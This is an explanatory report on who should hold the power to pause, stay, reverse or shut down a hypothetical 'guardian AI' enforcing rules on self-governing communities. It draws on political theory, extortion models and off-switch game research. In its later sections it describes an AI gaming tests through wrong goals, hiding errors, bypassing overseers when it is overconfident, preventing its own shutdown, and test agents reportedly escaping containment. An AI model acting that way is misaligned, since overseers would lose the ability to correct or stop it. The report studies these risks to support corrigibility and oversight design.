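# Who should be able to suspend or override a guardian AI?

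## What is a guardian AI, and what does overriding it mean?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system with the power to enforce a limited set of common rules, called the framework, on communities that otherwise govern themselves. A framework might forbid communities to attack each other, forbid work on weapons that could kill people beyond a community's border, and guarantee every resident the right to leave. Each community would still set its own rules on taxes, schools, religion and family law. The guardian would monitor compliance and act on breaches, for instance by closing a building or blocking a convoy. An override is any human power to suspend the guardian or reverse its decisions, and an override holder is the person or body that may lawfully use one.

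No AI system today has a guardian AI's authority over a population, and there is little scholarship on the idea. Rost (2026) examined a closely related idea in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and found no established literature that addresses it directly. Anyone deciding who should be able to stop a guardian AI therefore has to reason from political theory, older institutions with similar powers, and recent disputes over who may halt ordinary AI systems.

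### Where the idea comes from

The division between common rules and free communities comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. He knew that readers might find such a state uninspiring, so he argued that its structure is exactly what can be saved from the utopian tradition. Bader's *The framework for utopia* describes the minimal state as a "meta-utopia" that leaves people free to form communities around their own ideas of a good life. Nozick compares two methods of shaping a society. A design device builds to somebody's plan, while a filter device lets people try many arrangements and drop the ones that fail. If a guardian AI went beyond enforcing the common rules and began to favour one way of life, it would be replacing the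 filter with a design.

Nozick's enforcer is a human state. The idea that a machine could do the job appears in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom stressed that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. A superintelligent one (far more capable than any human) might go almost unnoticed in daily life, as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. That is close to a guardian AI, but if a human institution can really suspend the guardian, then the guardian alone is not the highest-level agency.

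One reason to want such an enforcer is the risk, raised in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), that someone will invent a technology that makes mass destruction cheap. Containing it could require extreme and novel forms of agreement, surveillance and restraint. One option the paper lists is a path of development that gives some actor enough of an advantage to stabilize the world in an emergency, perhaps by watching for dangerous projects and intercepting them in time. All of this depends on the arrival of superintelligence, which the paper explicitly assumes.

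In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already described a machine for that task. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology for a limited period, while humanity worked out how to create still more powerful AI safely. Goertzel disliked the idea and compared it to government, as something offensive but necessary. He thought an AI Nanny was almost surely impossible to build in 2011 but would be feasible within a couple of decades if people made a serious effort. He thought either a single party could install one without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments could do so by cooperating more closely than they do now.

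Goertzel's list of features for the AI Nanny gives no one outside the system the power to stop it, though two of its built-in goals come close. It would have a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misreading its goals. But the system itself would judge what people would oppose and whether their suggestions were sound. Goertzel conceded that it might misread even the instruction to be open-minded, and he offered no perfect solution. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* records a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence, which is the task the AI Nanny was supposed to buy time for.

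Later writers have used the name "guardian AI" for something much larger, a superintelligence that would remove every threat to human survival in advance and hold all other minds below a ceiling of intelligence. The guardian AI discussed here has a narrower job. Its nearest scholarly counterpart is what Rost calls bounded superintelligent authority, which has to meet five conditions:

- The system far exceeds any human or human institution across a broad range of matters relevant to governing.
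- A constitution restricts it to a specified domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty.
- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions can "constrain, suspend, replace, or dissolve" its role.
- Its authority needs periodic reauthorization.

In this report, a guardian AI has a restricted mandate and leaves communities to govern themselves. It must be strong enough to enforce the framework but need not be superintelligent. The definition leaves out human override and reauthorization because whether to have them, and in what form, is part of the dispute. Rost's condition on override refers to human institutions but does not specify which ones, or whether one institution should hold all four of the powers it lists.

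### An imagined federation

A hypothetical federation of twelve communities under one framework and one guardian makes the choices easier to compare. Three of the communities founded the federation and host the guardian's computers in their own territory.

In case A, the guardian orders one community to seal a laboratory within 24 hours because it considers the laboratory a pathogen risk. The community answers that its scientists are making a vaccine. Both claims could be true, since vaccine work can involve growing the pathogen the vaccine targets. Sealing the laboratory will destroy valuable medical work if the guardian has misread the evidence, but a delay could let an epidemic start if it hasn't.

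In case B, eight communities, including one founder, set out to seize a neighbour's river. The guardian stops them, which is what the framework exists to do. The eight, who make up two-thirds of the federation, then demand the guardian's suspension. The other two founders are among the four communities outside the alliance.

Case A may call for an override, and case B is an attempt to misuse one. An arrangement has to handle both well. If the holder of the override power can act quickly and on slight evidence, they might rescue the vaccine in case A but give away the river just as quickly in case B.

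### Five powers and a restart

People who talk about "switching off" an AI system often don't distinguish between several different powers. The table lists five of them, along with the power to restart the system.

| Power | What the holder does | What happens to other enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| General pause | Halts all of the guardian's enforcement for a time | It stops for every community alike |
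| Stay | Halts one decision while someone examines it | It continues |
| Reversal | Cancels one decision for good | It continues |
| Rule change | Alters the framework or the guardian's instructions for applying it | It continues under the new rules |
| Permanent shutdown | Ends the guardian | It ends, unless the communities find another enforcer |
| Restart | Returns the guardian to work, or puts a stayed order back into force | It resumes on whatever terms the holder sets |

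A general pause, a stay and a reversal are overrides. Changing the guardian's rules is closer to legislation, and shutting it down permanently is closer to abolishing an office. A body that corrects the guardian's mistakes needs neither of these larger powers.

The laboratory in case A needs a stay, because someone has to act within 24 hours, before anyone can know who is right. To grant a stay, the holder only has to decide that the question deserves a closer look. A holder who could only reverse decisions would have to settle the science in a day or let the seal take effect. A general pause would also keep the laboratory open, but it would lift enforcement everywhere, including at the river. Even a stay carries a risk, because the laboratory keeps working during the examination. The holder could reduce that risk by attaching terms, such as allowing staff to tend their cultures but not to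 let any sample leave the building.

In case B, the eight communities could take their neighbour's water by several of these routes. A general pause would leave their neighbour unprotected, but it would also leave the eight unprotected from one another. A selective override would suit them better. This is a stay or reversal that benefits or exposes a particular community while enforcement continues for the rest. If the eight could lift only the river order, they would take the water and keep the guardian's protection for themselves. A rule change would serve them equally well. If they amended the framework to exclude rivers, the guardian could follow its instructions exactly while they seized the water, and nobody would need to override it. Strict limits on stays therefore do little to protect the neighbour if the same eight communities can rewrite the rules at will.

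The power to restart a guardian is easy to forget. If nobody has the authority to end a pause, the pause is effectively a shutdown. If the federation allowed the eight a one-week pause but required their consent to end it, they could keep the guardian paused for as long as they liked. Letting the guardian decide when to resume would also be a mistake, because a pause would then last only as long as the guardian accepted it.

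Restarting is already a practical issue for AI systems. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts how the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Perez, a law professor, also surveyed forty AI governance instruments and finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restore access in an orderly way.

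He also points out that successfully halting a system does not undo what it has already done. If the founders cut power to the guardian an hour after the laboratory's doors had locked, the doors would stay locked until someone with the authority to open them did so. Opening them would not restore any cultures that had died inside.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice, of which the button or switch is only a part. He divides it into four questions:

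1. What can people technically halt, at which point, how fast, and with what side effects?
2. Who may halt it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a halt?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

Questions about who should be able to stop a machine are easy to answer for an escalator. Its motor stops at once, anyone present may press the red button, the danger is visible, and a passer-by knows enough to act. Even so, people sometimes fail to stop an escalator when they should, or stop it when they shouldn't. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also injure riders, because the emergency stop is abrupt. The corresponding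 errors for a guardian AI are a missed stop, where nobody overrides the guardian although it is acting wrongly, and a wrongful stop, where somebody overrides it although it is acting properly.

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can release the gas that operators want to contain, so they have to shut it down in a set order, and US law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Perez's comparison suggests a working rule: the more dangerous it is to stop a system, and the harder it is to recognize the danger of letting it run, the narrower the group that can safely hold the power to stop it.

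A guardian AI would be harder than either. The three founders house its computers, but its orders reach locks, vehicles and officials in all twelve communities, and halting it at one site may leave activity running at another. In case A, the readings that led to the order came from the guardian's own monitoring, so anyone with the power to override it would be judging it partly on evidence it supplied. The laboratory's staff know best what they are growing, but they also have the strongest interest in staying open. The neighbours would bear much of the risk and may not know any virology.

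From here on, this report addresses Perez's question of authority, which is who may halt the guardian. It discusses the other three questions and the machine's own conduct where they limit the answer. A lawful order to stop achieves little if the guardian can ignore it, so the guardian would need to be corrigible. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them, even where it has incentives to resist. Rost treats corrigibility as a political requirement as well as a technical one, under which identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override, and using that authority must not require abilities they lack. In the imagined federation, that rules out any override holder who cannot tell a case like the laboratory from a case like the river.

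## Does whoever can override the guardian become the real ruler?

If the communities give someone the power to halt the guardian, they may only have replaced one ruler with another. The guardian's orders would stand only as long as the override holder allowed, so the guardian looks like a subordinate, however strong it is. The main arguments that the holder would be the real ruler come from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and Carl Schmitt in the twentieth. The replies to them suggest that an override alone does not amount to rule. Much depends on whether the holder can remove one community's protection while keeping its own.

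### The case for a hidden sovereign

Hobbes used the word "sovereign" for the person or assembly with the highest power in a state. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a king whose power is limited "is not superior to him or them that have the ...", and so is not sovereign. Hobbes concludes that the body with the right to limit the king was sovereign all along. His example is ancient Sparta, where the kings led the armies but, in his view, magistrates called ephors held sovereignty. On this reasoning, whoever can override a guardian AI is sovereign, as the ephors were, even if the guardian commands locks, vehicles and robots.

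Hobbes thought that another layer of oversight would only move the problem. Later in *Leviathan*, he rejects the idea that the civil laws bind the sovereign. He argues that setting the laws above the sovereign also sets a judge above him with power to punish him, which makes the judge a new sovereign. The new sovereign needs a judge for the same reason, "and so continually without end". Hobbes also opposed dividing the power, because he believed that divided powers destroy each other. Where one body raised the money, one man commanded and three parties had to agree on the laws, he saw three factions instead of a state.

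None of this shows that the sovereign has to be a tyrant. Hobbes calls a state a democracy when an assembly of all the people holds the highest power. If all twelve communities of the imagined federation held the override together, he could accept that they were the real rulers. His remarks on Judea are more troubling. The Roman people governed Judea through an official they sent there, and Hobbes calls this a monarchy "of one people, over another people", although the Romans counted as a democracy at home. By the same logic, if eight communities controlled the override and the other four had no say, the eight would together be a monarch over the four.

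Schmitt, a German jurist, opens *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," in George Schwab's translation. An exception, for Schmitt, is a danger so extreme that existing law cannot specify what to do about it. He argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, so somebody has to decide whether conditions are normal. The rules cannot fully settle that decision in advance, and a constitution can at most name who makes it. Schmitt found the same idea in Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist who held that the mark of sovereignty was the authority to suspend valid law, either in general or in a specific case. Bodin's two kinds of suspension correspond closely to a general pause of the guardian and a stay of one order.

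An override holder still has less power than Schmitt's sovereign, who decides whether there is an emergency, what to do about it, and whether normal conditions have returned. Someone who can pause the guardian decides whether there is an emergency and, if they also control the restart, whether it is over. But permission to stop the guardian isn't permission to do whatever seems necessary while it is off. Schmitt wrote that many emergency measures fall short of an exception, which for him meant unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire legal order. A stay for a vaccine laboratory falls far short of that. A general pause with no end date comes closer, particularly if the holder has the only army.

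Under the German constitution of 1919, the president could declare an emergency, and parliament could demand an end to it at any time. Schmitt granted that such controls, along with time limits and lists of permitted powers, make the question of sovereignty less significant, but he denied that they eliminate it. Making it less significant may be enough for communities that want to avoid a new master.

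Carl Schmitt's later career is a reason to be wary of emergency power that the law does not limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt*, he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents. Scholars still dispute how far his earlier theory led him to support the Nazis.

### Limits with nobody above them

One reply to Schmitt is that law can settle who decides as well as what they should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern legal systems contain rules of competence, which assign disputed questions to particular people or institutions. A final decision may bind everybody even when it is wrong, but that doesn't put the person who made it above the law. The entry adds that in many western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole law. Those countries may be badly prepared for an extreme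 emergency, but it is implausible that they have no legal order.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart went further and attacked the picture of law as orders from a sovereign whom people habitually obey. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a king called Rex whose subjects have obeyed him for years. When Rex dies, they have not yet obeyed his son, so a theory built on habit cannot explain why the son's first order is already law. Hart argues that while Rex was alive, people had already accepted a rule that the eldest son succeeds. Besides generally following such a rule, people treat departures from it as faults and criticism of those departures as justified, as chess players do when somebody moves the queen wrongly.

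Once Rex's authority rests on an accepted rule, Hart sees no reason why Rex's own laws should not bind him. A rule that creates an office can also limit its powers, even if no higher office exists. An office can therefore be both supreme and limited, which Hobbes thought impossible. Suppose the framework gives a panel final authority over stays, caps each stay at thirty days and grants the panel no other power. Nobody could overrule the panel on a stay, but its order would be void on the thirty-first day, and officials would be right to ignore it.

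In another chapter, *The Variety of Laws*, Hart calls the idea of a supreme sovereign misleading because little in any actual legal system corresponds to it. According to course notes from Pomona College, he asked instead which bodies have the power to make, change or interpret the other rules. For a guardian, that means asking who may pause it, who may stay an order, who may reverse one, who may amend the framework and who may restart enforcement. These might be five different bodies, none superior to the rest.

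This reply depends on people continuing to accept the rules. Hart concedes that a society can stop accepting them, and that during a revolution it may be unclear for a time whether it has. Rex's limits depended only on people, but a guardian's software must also respond to the limit on a stay. If the software obeys anyone who presents the right keys, a stay will keep working after thirty days even if every official considers it void. Under Hart's account, the holder of the power could also follow every rule about the length and form of a stay and still use the power to frighten people into obedience.

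### Guards in a circle

Hobbes's endless series of judges resembles a much older problem, the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards themselves. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He observed that the chain of guards can loop back on itself. Otherwise every guard would need a new one, the supply would run out, and enforcement would look impossible. In his example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard has a watcher and none is at the top.

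Elections can also turn a chain of oversight into a loop. In Hurwicz's example, officials who are supposed to protect citizens from dangerous people are corrupt, and so are their supervisors. If the supervisors are elected, the citizens can vote them out, even though the citizens are themselves subject to the lower officials. A federation could copy this. The guardian would police the communities, the override holders would check the guardian, and the communities would choose and dismiss the holders.

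Accountability would be much weaker if the guardian were the only check on whoever holds the override power, because the holder could pause the guardian whenever it was about to act against them. The communities must be able to remove the holder without relying on the guardian.

Hurwicz says his circle works only if watching makes the guards behave honestly. Three guards could instead agree to split the treasure. He expected success to come partly from self-interest and partly from people he calls intervenors, whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. In his example of self-interest, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own superiors. Senior judicial officials broke the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their careers. He did not claim that such methods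 always work, and he cites the prohibition of alcohol as a law that was never effectively enforced.

Hurwicz also gives a test that applies to an override. A rule works when people find their legal choices more attractive than the illegal ones open to them. He calls the full set of choices, legal and illegal, the "true game", and it can differ sharply from the game the rules describe. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, but an equilibrium among legal choices may collapse once a player considers illegal ones. For example, a framework might tell the override holder to act only when the guardian has made a mistake, but in the true game the holder can also offer the override for sale.

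### How a power to stop becomes a power to command

An override, like the veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council, is formally a power to stop, not a power to command. Its holder can block or cancel what the guardian does, but can't make people pay a tax or rewrite a school curriculum. But communities that rely on the guardian may have given up most of their own defences, and a holder who can take away their protection can demand almost anything in return for leaving it in place.

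Suppose the holder is one of the twelve communities and can use a selective override to lift the guardian's protection from one other community. If it does, the holder loses 1, perhaps in trade, and the victim loses 50, in arbitrary units. If the holder threatens to do this and the victim believes it, the victim is better off giving up anything worth up to 50 than losing its protection. The holder could demand money, a vote, a piece of land or a change in the victim's religious law.

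If the holder can only order a general pause, doing so would remove its own protection too and raise its loss to 20. The victim still stands to lose 50 and would still pay to prevent it, but it has more reason to suspect a bluff. The other ten communities would also lose their protection, so they have a reason to take the victim's side, whereas after a selective override they might keep quiet and hope the holder leaves them alone.

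If the two sides will deal with each other only once, and the holder gains nothing from the victim's exposure, neither threat is credible. Once the victim has refused to pay, carrying out the threat would only leave the holder worse off by 1 or 20. A self-interested holder would back down, and a victim that foresees this can safely refuse.

A selective override harms the holder less than a general pause does, and this matters once the holder has something to gain. Say the victim owns a river that the holder could seize, worth 10 to the holder. A selective override would leave the holder 9 better off, so the threat is credible even in a single encounter. A general pause would leave it 10 worse off, so threatening one would not be credible in a single encounter. Even with a credible threat, the holder may find it hard to collect a payment. It would still gain by seizing the river after being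 paid, so the victim may not believe its promise to leave the river alone.

Uncertainty helps the holder of the override. A victim that would lose 50 without its protection, and sees a one-in-five chance of losing that protection if it refuses to pay, expects to lose 10 by refusing. It might reasonably pay up to 10, even if the holder is bluffing.

Repeated dealings help the holder far more. Suppose the holder demands 10 in every round, and the victim will never pay again after seeing the holder back down. Carrying out a threat now costs the holder *c*, but it preserves the payments from the next round onwards. Let *δ* be the value to the holder today of a payment of 1 in the next round. It is low if the holder is impatient or expects to lose the power soon. The future payments are then worth 10(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), which equals 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The threat is credible if this is more than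 *c*, that is, if *δ* is greater than *c*/(*c* + 10).

| | Selective override | General pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the holder | 1 | 20 |
| Cost to the victim | 50 | 50 |
| Gain from the victim's exposure that makes the threat credible in a single encounter | More than 1 | More than 20 |
| *δ* that makes it credible when the holder demands 10 a round | More than 0.09 | More than 0.67 |
| *δ* that makes it credible when the holder demands 40 a round | More than 0.02 | More than 0.33 |

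Almost any holder who expects to keep the power for a while could make the selective threat credible. To make the threat of a general pause credible, a holder must be more patient or demand more. Restricting a holder to general pauses therefore makes extortion harder but doesn't rule it out. Repetition also makes it easier to believe a holder's promise not to attack after being paid, because a holder who broke it would lose future payments.

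Extortion is not inevitable, however. If the communities agree that none of them will ever pay, and the holder believes them, carrying out a threat won't help the holder collect payments later. The communities would have to hold one another to that agreement. Hurwicz notes that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner stressed this kind of mutual enforcement, in contrast to Hobbes, who insisted on an outside enforcer.

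A known end date also weakens the threat. In the last round, the holder has no future concessions to protect, so it would not carry out a threat that also harms itself, and the victim need not give in. The holder then has no future concessions to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People do not always reason that far ahead, so an end date gives less protection in practice than in theory.

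The holder can also demand something in return for *using* the override. In the laboratory case, it could demand half the vaccine in exchange for staying the guardian's order. If the laboratory refuses, the holder loses nothing by not acting. Making threats damaging to the holder does not help here, because the laboratory needs the holder to act.

### Power that nobody uses

In the arguments so far, an override does harm only if somebody might use or sell it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter standard. As Rost summarizes his view, freedom is non-domination, so you are unfree if anyone has the capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never do. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave's comfort depends entirely on the master's goodwill.

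On Pettit's view, every community that the override holder could expose at will is already unfree, even if the holder has never lifted anybody's protection or asked for a favour. Its leaders have to consider what the holder might think when they choose their allies or set their taxes. They may give way on something without ever receiving a threat, and to an outside observer the community would seem to be making its own decisions. By contrast, the calculation above would put the victim's loss at zero if the chance of a selective override really were zero.

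A sceptic could object that everyone lives among people capable of hurting them, and that a harm which never happens is no harm. But laws and courts restrain ordinary neighbours, and Pettit is concerned with a capacity that nothing restrains. The communities also cannot confirm that the chance of harm is zero, and a promise from today's holder does not bind the next one. The sceptic is still partly right, because a holder who might plausibly ruin a community is a more urgent problem than one who almost certainly never will, and Pettit's definition alone does not rank them.

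The same standard applies to the guardian. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who have no effective way to contest what it does. Refusing to create an override, for fear of creating a ruler, would therefore leave communities dominated by the machine, while giving the override to a single unchecked holder would let that holder dominate them through it. Pettit's condition for government without domination is that citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power. By that measure, the communities that live under the guardian have to share control of whoever holds the override.

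Rost doubts that better institutions alone could meet this standard if the governor were permanently far more capable than the people it governed. People can contest interference only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and they might not understand the governor well enough to tell. He thinks the problem requires new political theory. The problem would be milder if the guardian were not superintelligent, or if outsiders could check the evidence behind its orders for themselves.

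### When an override becomes rule

An override has become a form of rule when its holder can use it to get their way on matters that the framework leaves to the communities. Five conditions push it in that direction:

- There is a single holder. Nobody else has to agree before the holder carries out a threat, and nobody else can restore the protection. A group that always votes together, like the eight allies in the river case, is a single holder for this purpose.
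- The holder can use the override selectively. In the example, this cut the cost of a threat from 20 to 1 and gave the other ten communities a reason to stay out of the dispute.
- There is no time limit. A longer suspension usually does the victim more harm, so the holder can charge more to avoid it, and a holder with no fixed term never reaches a last round. A limit on paper may not hold, though. In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes remarks that assemblies which appointed temporary dictators lost their power to them more often than infant kings lost theirs to regents.
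- The holder controls who replaces the holders. Hobbes argued that an elected king who may appoint his successor is no longer elective. Control over replacements also breaks the circle of guards, because the communities can no longer remove a holder who abuses the power.
- The holder is immune from the guardian. The framework might exempt the holder openly, or the holder might be able to stay any order against itself. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes reasons that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to the laws at all.

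Some of these conditions matter much more in combination. A single official who could order only one 48-hour pause, which exposed every community including her own, would have little to bargain with. If she could choose which community to expose and suspend any order that exposed her own, she could threaten the others with almost no risk to it. If she could also name her successor, the others would have no lawful way to end the threat when she left office.

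## What is the danger if no one can stop the guardian?

The simplest way to prevent an override holder from becoming the real ruler is to have no override. The communities would agree on the framework, start the guardian, and keep no power to pause it or reverse its orders. This has advantages, but nobody could correct the guardian if it misread a situation, if its rules went out of date, or if its designers had given it the wrong goals.

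### The case for having no override

In the river case, the eight allied communities demand the guardian's suspension because somebody can grant it. If nobody could, they would gain nothing by lobbying, bribing or threatening anyone, and their neighbour could more safely do without an army. Nobody could use an override for extortion either.

An override can also be stolen. Suppose plotters have a 1% chance each year of seizing it, perhaps through a coup in one of the founding communities. Over fifty years, they have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If there were no override, they would have to defeat the guardian by force or break into its software.

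Even if the guardian had no switch, people would still write its goals. Plotters could corrupt it before it starts work, and nobody could undo the damage afterwards. The neighbour would also be unsafe if the eight could still amend the framework to exclude rivers. To be safe from capture, the guardian would have to refuse amendments too, leaving the communities stuck with the rules they wrote at the start.

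Another argument is that human overrides would make the guardian's decisions worse. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI usually judges better, the human will be wrong in most disagreements.

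Adelstein would hand AI far more than the enforcement of a few common rules, but he sets conditions. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, and the systems should have stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. He also thinks an early handoff should be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take power back, so he does not support an unstoppable guardian at the outset. In a podcast interview with him, Forethought discussed the alternative of an irreversible handoff, in which people would tie themselves "to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not go to the Sirens.

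Adelstein responds to the fear of an irreversible handoff by arguing that leaving power with humans who might later pass it to AI is not obviously less risky than giving it to AI systems that might later pass it back. He points out that humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But human rulers die and depend on subordinates who may refuse to obey, and a machine need not have either weakness. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. A mistake in an unstoppable guardian could therefore last far longer than any human regime.

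### Three kinds of mistake

The guardian could misread the facts. In the laboratory case, it might keep the seal in place even after every virologist in the federation had explained that the work was harmless. It might listen to them, but it alone would judge whether they were right, and more evidence might not help if the fault lay in how it weighed evidence.

A rule can also become wrong while the guardian applies it perfectly. Suppose the framework treats any drone that crosses a border without permission as an attack, because only armies flew drones when the communities wrote the framework. Twenty years later, hospitals use drones to deliver blood, and the guardian keeps shooting them down. Even if everybody agreed about the facts, the guardian could not accept the new rule that the communities need.

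The worst mistake is to give the guardian the wrong goals. Its designers might train it to reduce reports of border violence, hoping it would keep the peace. It might learn that frightening witnesses into silence works just as well. If no test gave it a chance to frighten anyone, it would pass them all. AI systems have already gone beyond what people authorized them to do. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

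These mistakes need different remedies. A stay can deal with a misreading, and a rule change can fix an outdated rule, but a guardian with the wrong goals may need permanent shutdown. Such a guardian would also have reasons to hide its misreadings and resist changes to its rules, so this mistake, the worst of the three, could prevent the other two from being fixed.

### When a guardian gains by deferring

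Whether a guardian would leave an override intact depends partly on whether it gains by deferring to whoever holds it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this question with a simple model. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

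Suppose a guardian is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows the average value of each choice, based on these invented numbers.

| The guardian's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | +10 | 0 | 6 |
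| Defer to one who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 4 |
| Defer to one who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Defer to one who errs 50% of the time | +5 | −5 | 1 |

A perfect overseer allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the overseer is wrong with probability *e* about good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. Acting alone is worth 2, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.4. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

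The limit of 0.4 comes from the guardian's doubt about whether the action is good. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting alone is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the holder is wrong less often than the guardian expects to be. A guardian that is 95% sure the action is good does better by waiting only if the holder errs less than 5% of the time.

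Override holders might struggle to meet that standard. In the laboratory case, they could err because they know too little virology, because an epidemic frightens them, or because somebody has paid them. The imperfect human in the original model makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but a holder under political pressure may make them mostly when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Some holders would not try to judge correctly. The eight communities at the river would stop every order against them, good or bad, so deferring to them on those orders would be worth 0.

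All this assumes that the guardian has judged its own reliability correctly. Suppose it is 95% sure of an action but is right only 60% of the time, and the holder errs 20% of the time. The communities would get an expected 4 if the guardian deferred to the holder and 2 if it acted alone. But the guardian, relying on its own estimate, would expect 7.5 from deferring and 9 from acting alone, so it would bypass the holder. The communities need a guardian that obeys a lawful override even when it expects a worse result from obeying.

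If the holder errs 45% of the time, a guardian that defers is worth 1.5, while one that acts alone is worth 2. But if the guardian's goals are so bad that only one in five of its actions is good, acting alone is worth −6 and deferring is worth −2.5. The communities can expect to gain from this deference if they think the chance of such bad goals is more than one in eight. Nobody suspects Carlsen of trying to lose, so the comparison with him leaves out this risk.

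Designers could make the guardian less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what is good only from the human. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. A guardian that monitors twelve communities would have many other sources.

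The guardian would also know things that the holder does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model to cases where each side has information that the other lacks. In one example, an AI helps a human delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. Code for the new version crashes an old system, while code for the old version just fails on a new one. If the AI always waits for approval, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though the AI's goals match the human's exactly and the human is perfectly rational.

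An AI that can pass on everything it has observed can safely leave every decision to the human. Passing on only part of it is less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that more information never lowers the best expected payoff, but that giving the human more can make the AI defer less. This is a reason to make the guardian hand over all its laboratory readings, not just a summary. The holder would still need experts who could understand the readings and a way to check that the guardian had not altered them.

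### An agent that prefers to keep running

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the first of his shutdown theorems, about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent is consistent in several ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and it plans by reasoning backwards from the outcomes it predicts. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers some outcome it predicts if the button is not pressed to some outcome it predicts if the button is pressed, and it will reliably cause the press if its preference runs the other way.

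A guardian that cares about enforcing the framework would presumably rather keep working than stand idle during an invasion. Under Thornley's conditions, that preference is enough to make it prevent a pause. Designers could try to compensate it for being switched off, but too much compensation would give the guardian a reason to provoke a shutdown. It might frighten the holders into pressing the button, leaving everyone unprotected.

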